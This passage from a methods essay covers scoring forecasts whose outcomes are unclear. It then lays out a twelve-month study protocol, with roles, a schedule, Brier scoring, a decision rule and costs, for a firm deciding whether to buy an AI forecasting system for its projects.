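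A study of accuracy is simpler if researchers wait until the result is known before showing the forecasts to anyone who could act on them, though the firm then misses some useful warnings. If secrecy is impossible, short deadlines help because managers have less time to react.

The study needs to set a rule in advance for scoring forecasts on cancelled projects. Forecasters can divide 100% among three outcomes (on time, late, and cancelled or redefined), so the firm doesn't have to drop cancelled projects from the record.

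### Questions that never get a clear answer

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made in their normal work over about six years. Two outside experts judged what had happened and agreed on 90% of a sample that both rated. About a fifth of the forecasts with a numerical probability had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague.

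Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts whose outcomes were partial or unknown. To check whether that mattered, they counted events that had partly happened as 0.75, those that had mostly not happened as 0.25 and unknown results as 0.5. The average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090, so their conclusion that the analysts forecast well still held. This method is less suitable for ranking people because it favors cautious forecasts. When the result counts as 0.5, someone who said 50% gets a perfect score, while someone who said 90% gets 0.16.

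Organizations don't always check whether their predictions came true. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that 1,345 of Open Philanthropy's predictions were ready for scoring by March 2022. Staff had marked 743 true or false and 115 "Not Assessed", and hadn't yet scored the other 487. Many of the unscored predictions were about active grants awaiting a renewal decision, so they were not a random sample. GiveWell had a similar problem when it forecast what its own estimate of a water program's cost-effectiveness would be by April 2023, but didn't update the estimate in time. A firm should prefer questions that somebody already has to answer by a fixed date.

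When an important question has no clear answer, a firm can have a panel judge the outcome later or score forecasters against their peers. Panel members should not have worked on the project or seen the forecasts. Peer scoring compares each forecast with the average of the others, so it takes almost no extra work and gives a result immediately. But it gives a poor score to anyone who is right when most people are wrong. A firm should use it only after checking, on questions that a panel has also judged, that both methods give the same people high scores.

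### A twelve-month protocol for a firm of 2,000

The following protocol combines matched questions with different amounts of information. It is meant to help a firm decide whether to buy an AI forecasting system for its projects and whether to use public questions to find good forecasters among its staff.

**Roles**

- The chief operating officer signs the decision rule before the study starts and can't change it afterwards.
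- A full-time coordinator runs the study and keeps the forecasts secret. Two half-time question-writers come from outside the project teams.
- A security officer clears the files, and three panel members judge unclear results.
- The forecasters are 200 employees, 12 outsiders with strong public records and one AI system. Each project manager also gives a private forecast.

If employees drop out at the rate Katsagounos and colleagues saw, about 120 will finish.

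**Questions**

Each participant answers 90 questions. Forty are internal questions about whether a project will reach its next milestone by the date in the current plan. The coordinator draws the 40 projects at random from all those with a suitable milestone, so nobody can pick the easy ones. Another 40 are public questions about other organizations' deadlines, matched to the internal ones and with no market price that participants could copy. The last ten come from senior managers, who each name the question they most want answered, however vague it is.

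| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sign the rule, appoint the panel and list the projects |
| 2 | Write the questions and test them on 20 finished projects |
| 3 to 7 | Ask 18 questions a month, with answers due within four months |
| 8 to 11 | Collect results; the panel judges unclear ones |
| 12 | Open the forecasts, score them and apply the rule |

For each internal question, four outsiders chosen at random see only the question, four also get a brief, and four also get the file. The AI system answers the question under all three conditions. Forecasts people make about their own projects are scored separately because those people can affect the result.

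The security officer may exclude a secret project but must record its size and type, so that the firm can see whether the remaining projects are unusual. The AI provider must agree not to keep the data. If the firm is publicly traded, outsiders who see the files must agree not to trade its shares. The coordinator breaks secrecy only for a safety risk, and then excludes the affected question from the main score.

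**Scoring**

The main score is the Brier score for whether each project finishes on time, with late and cancelled projects both counting as No. Before anyone forecasts, each manager records what the firm would do at each probability and what each mistake would cost. The coordinator can then calculate what following each forecaster would have cost the firm. Raeth and Ludwig also compare this cost with the cost the forecasts led users to expect. A large difference means a manager can't budget from the forecasts, even if they usually lead to the right choice.

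An unclear result counts toward the main score if all three panel members agree on it. Otherwise, the question stays out of that score, and the coordinator repeats the analysis with the average of their judgments. The panel also judges the ten managers' questions, which are scored separately to test whether peer scoring could replace a panel in future.

**Decision rule**

1. The firm buys the AI system for a year if, with the full file, its Brier score on internal questions is at least 0.05 better than the managers' and following it would have cost less than following them.
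2. If the AI system is better by less than 0.05, the firm runs the study for another year. If it is no better, the firm stops.
3. If employees' public and internal scores have a correlation of at least 0.5 after correction for luck, the firm uses public questions to choose forecasters. Below 0.2, it uses only internal records. In between, it uses both.
4. If more than eight of the 40 milestone questions need the panel, the firm rewrites them before acting on any result.

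If the difference between the AI system's score and the managers' has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, a system that is truly no better than the managers would pass the 0.05 test about 6% of the time, and one that is 0.05 better would pass only half the time. The firm has to name the AI system as its candidate in advance, because if it could also pick the outsiders or the employees' average afterwards, the probability of passing by chance could reach about 17%. The third rule has a wide middle band because the margin of error on the correlation would be roughly ±0.2.

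At ten minutes a question, the 120 employees would spend 15 hours each, or 1,800 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost $180,000. Twelve outsiders working 60 hours each at the same rate would cost $72,000, and the coordinator and question-writers would also need salaries. A firm that only wants to test an AI system can save most of this money by leaving out the employees, the outsiders and the public questions.

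The protocol doesn't show whether managers would follow the forecasts. A firm that buys the system can find out in the second year by showing managers the forecasts for a random half of projects.
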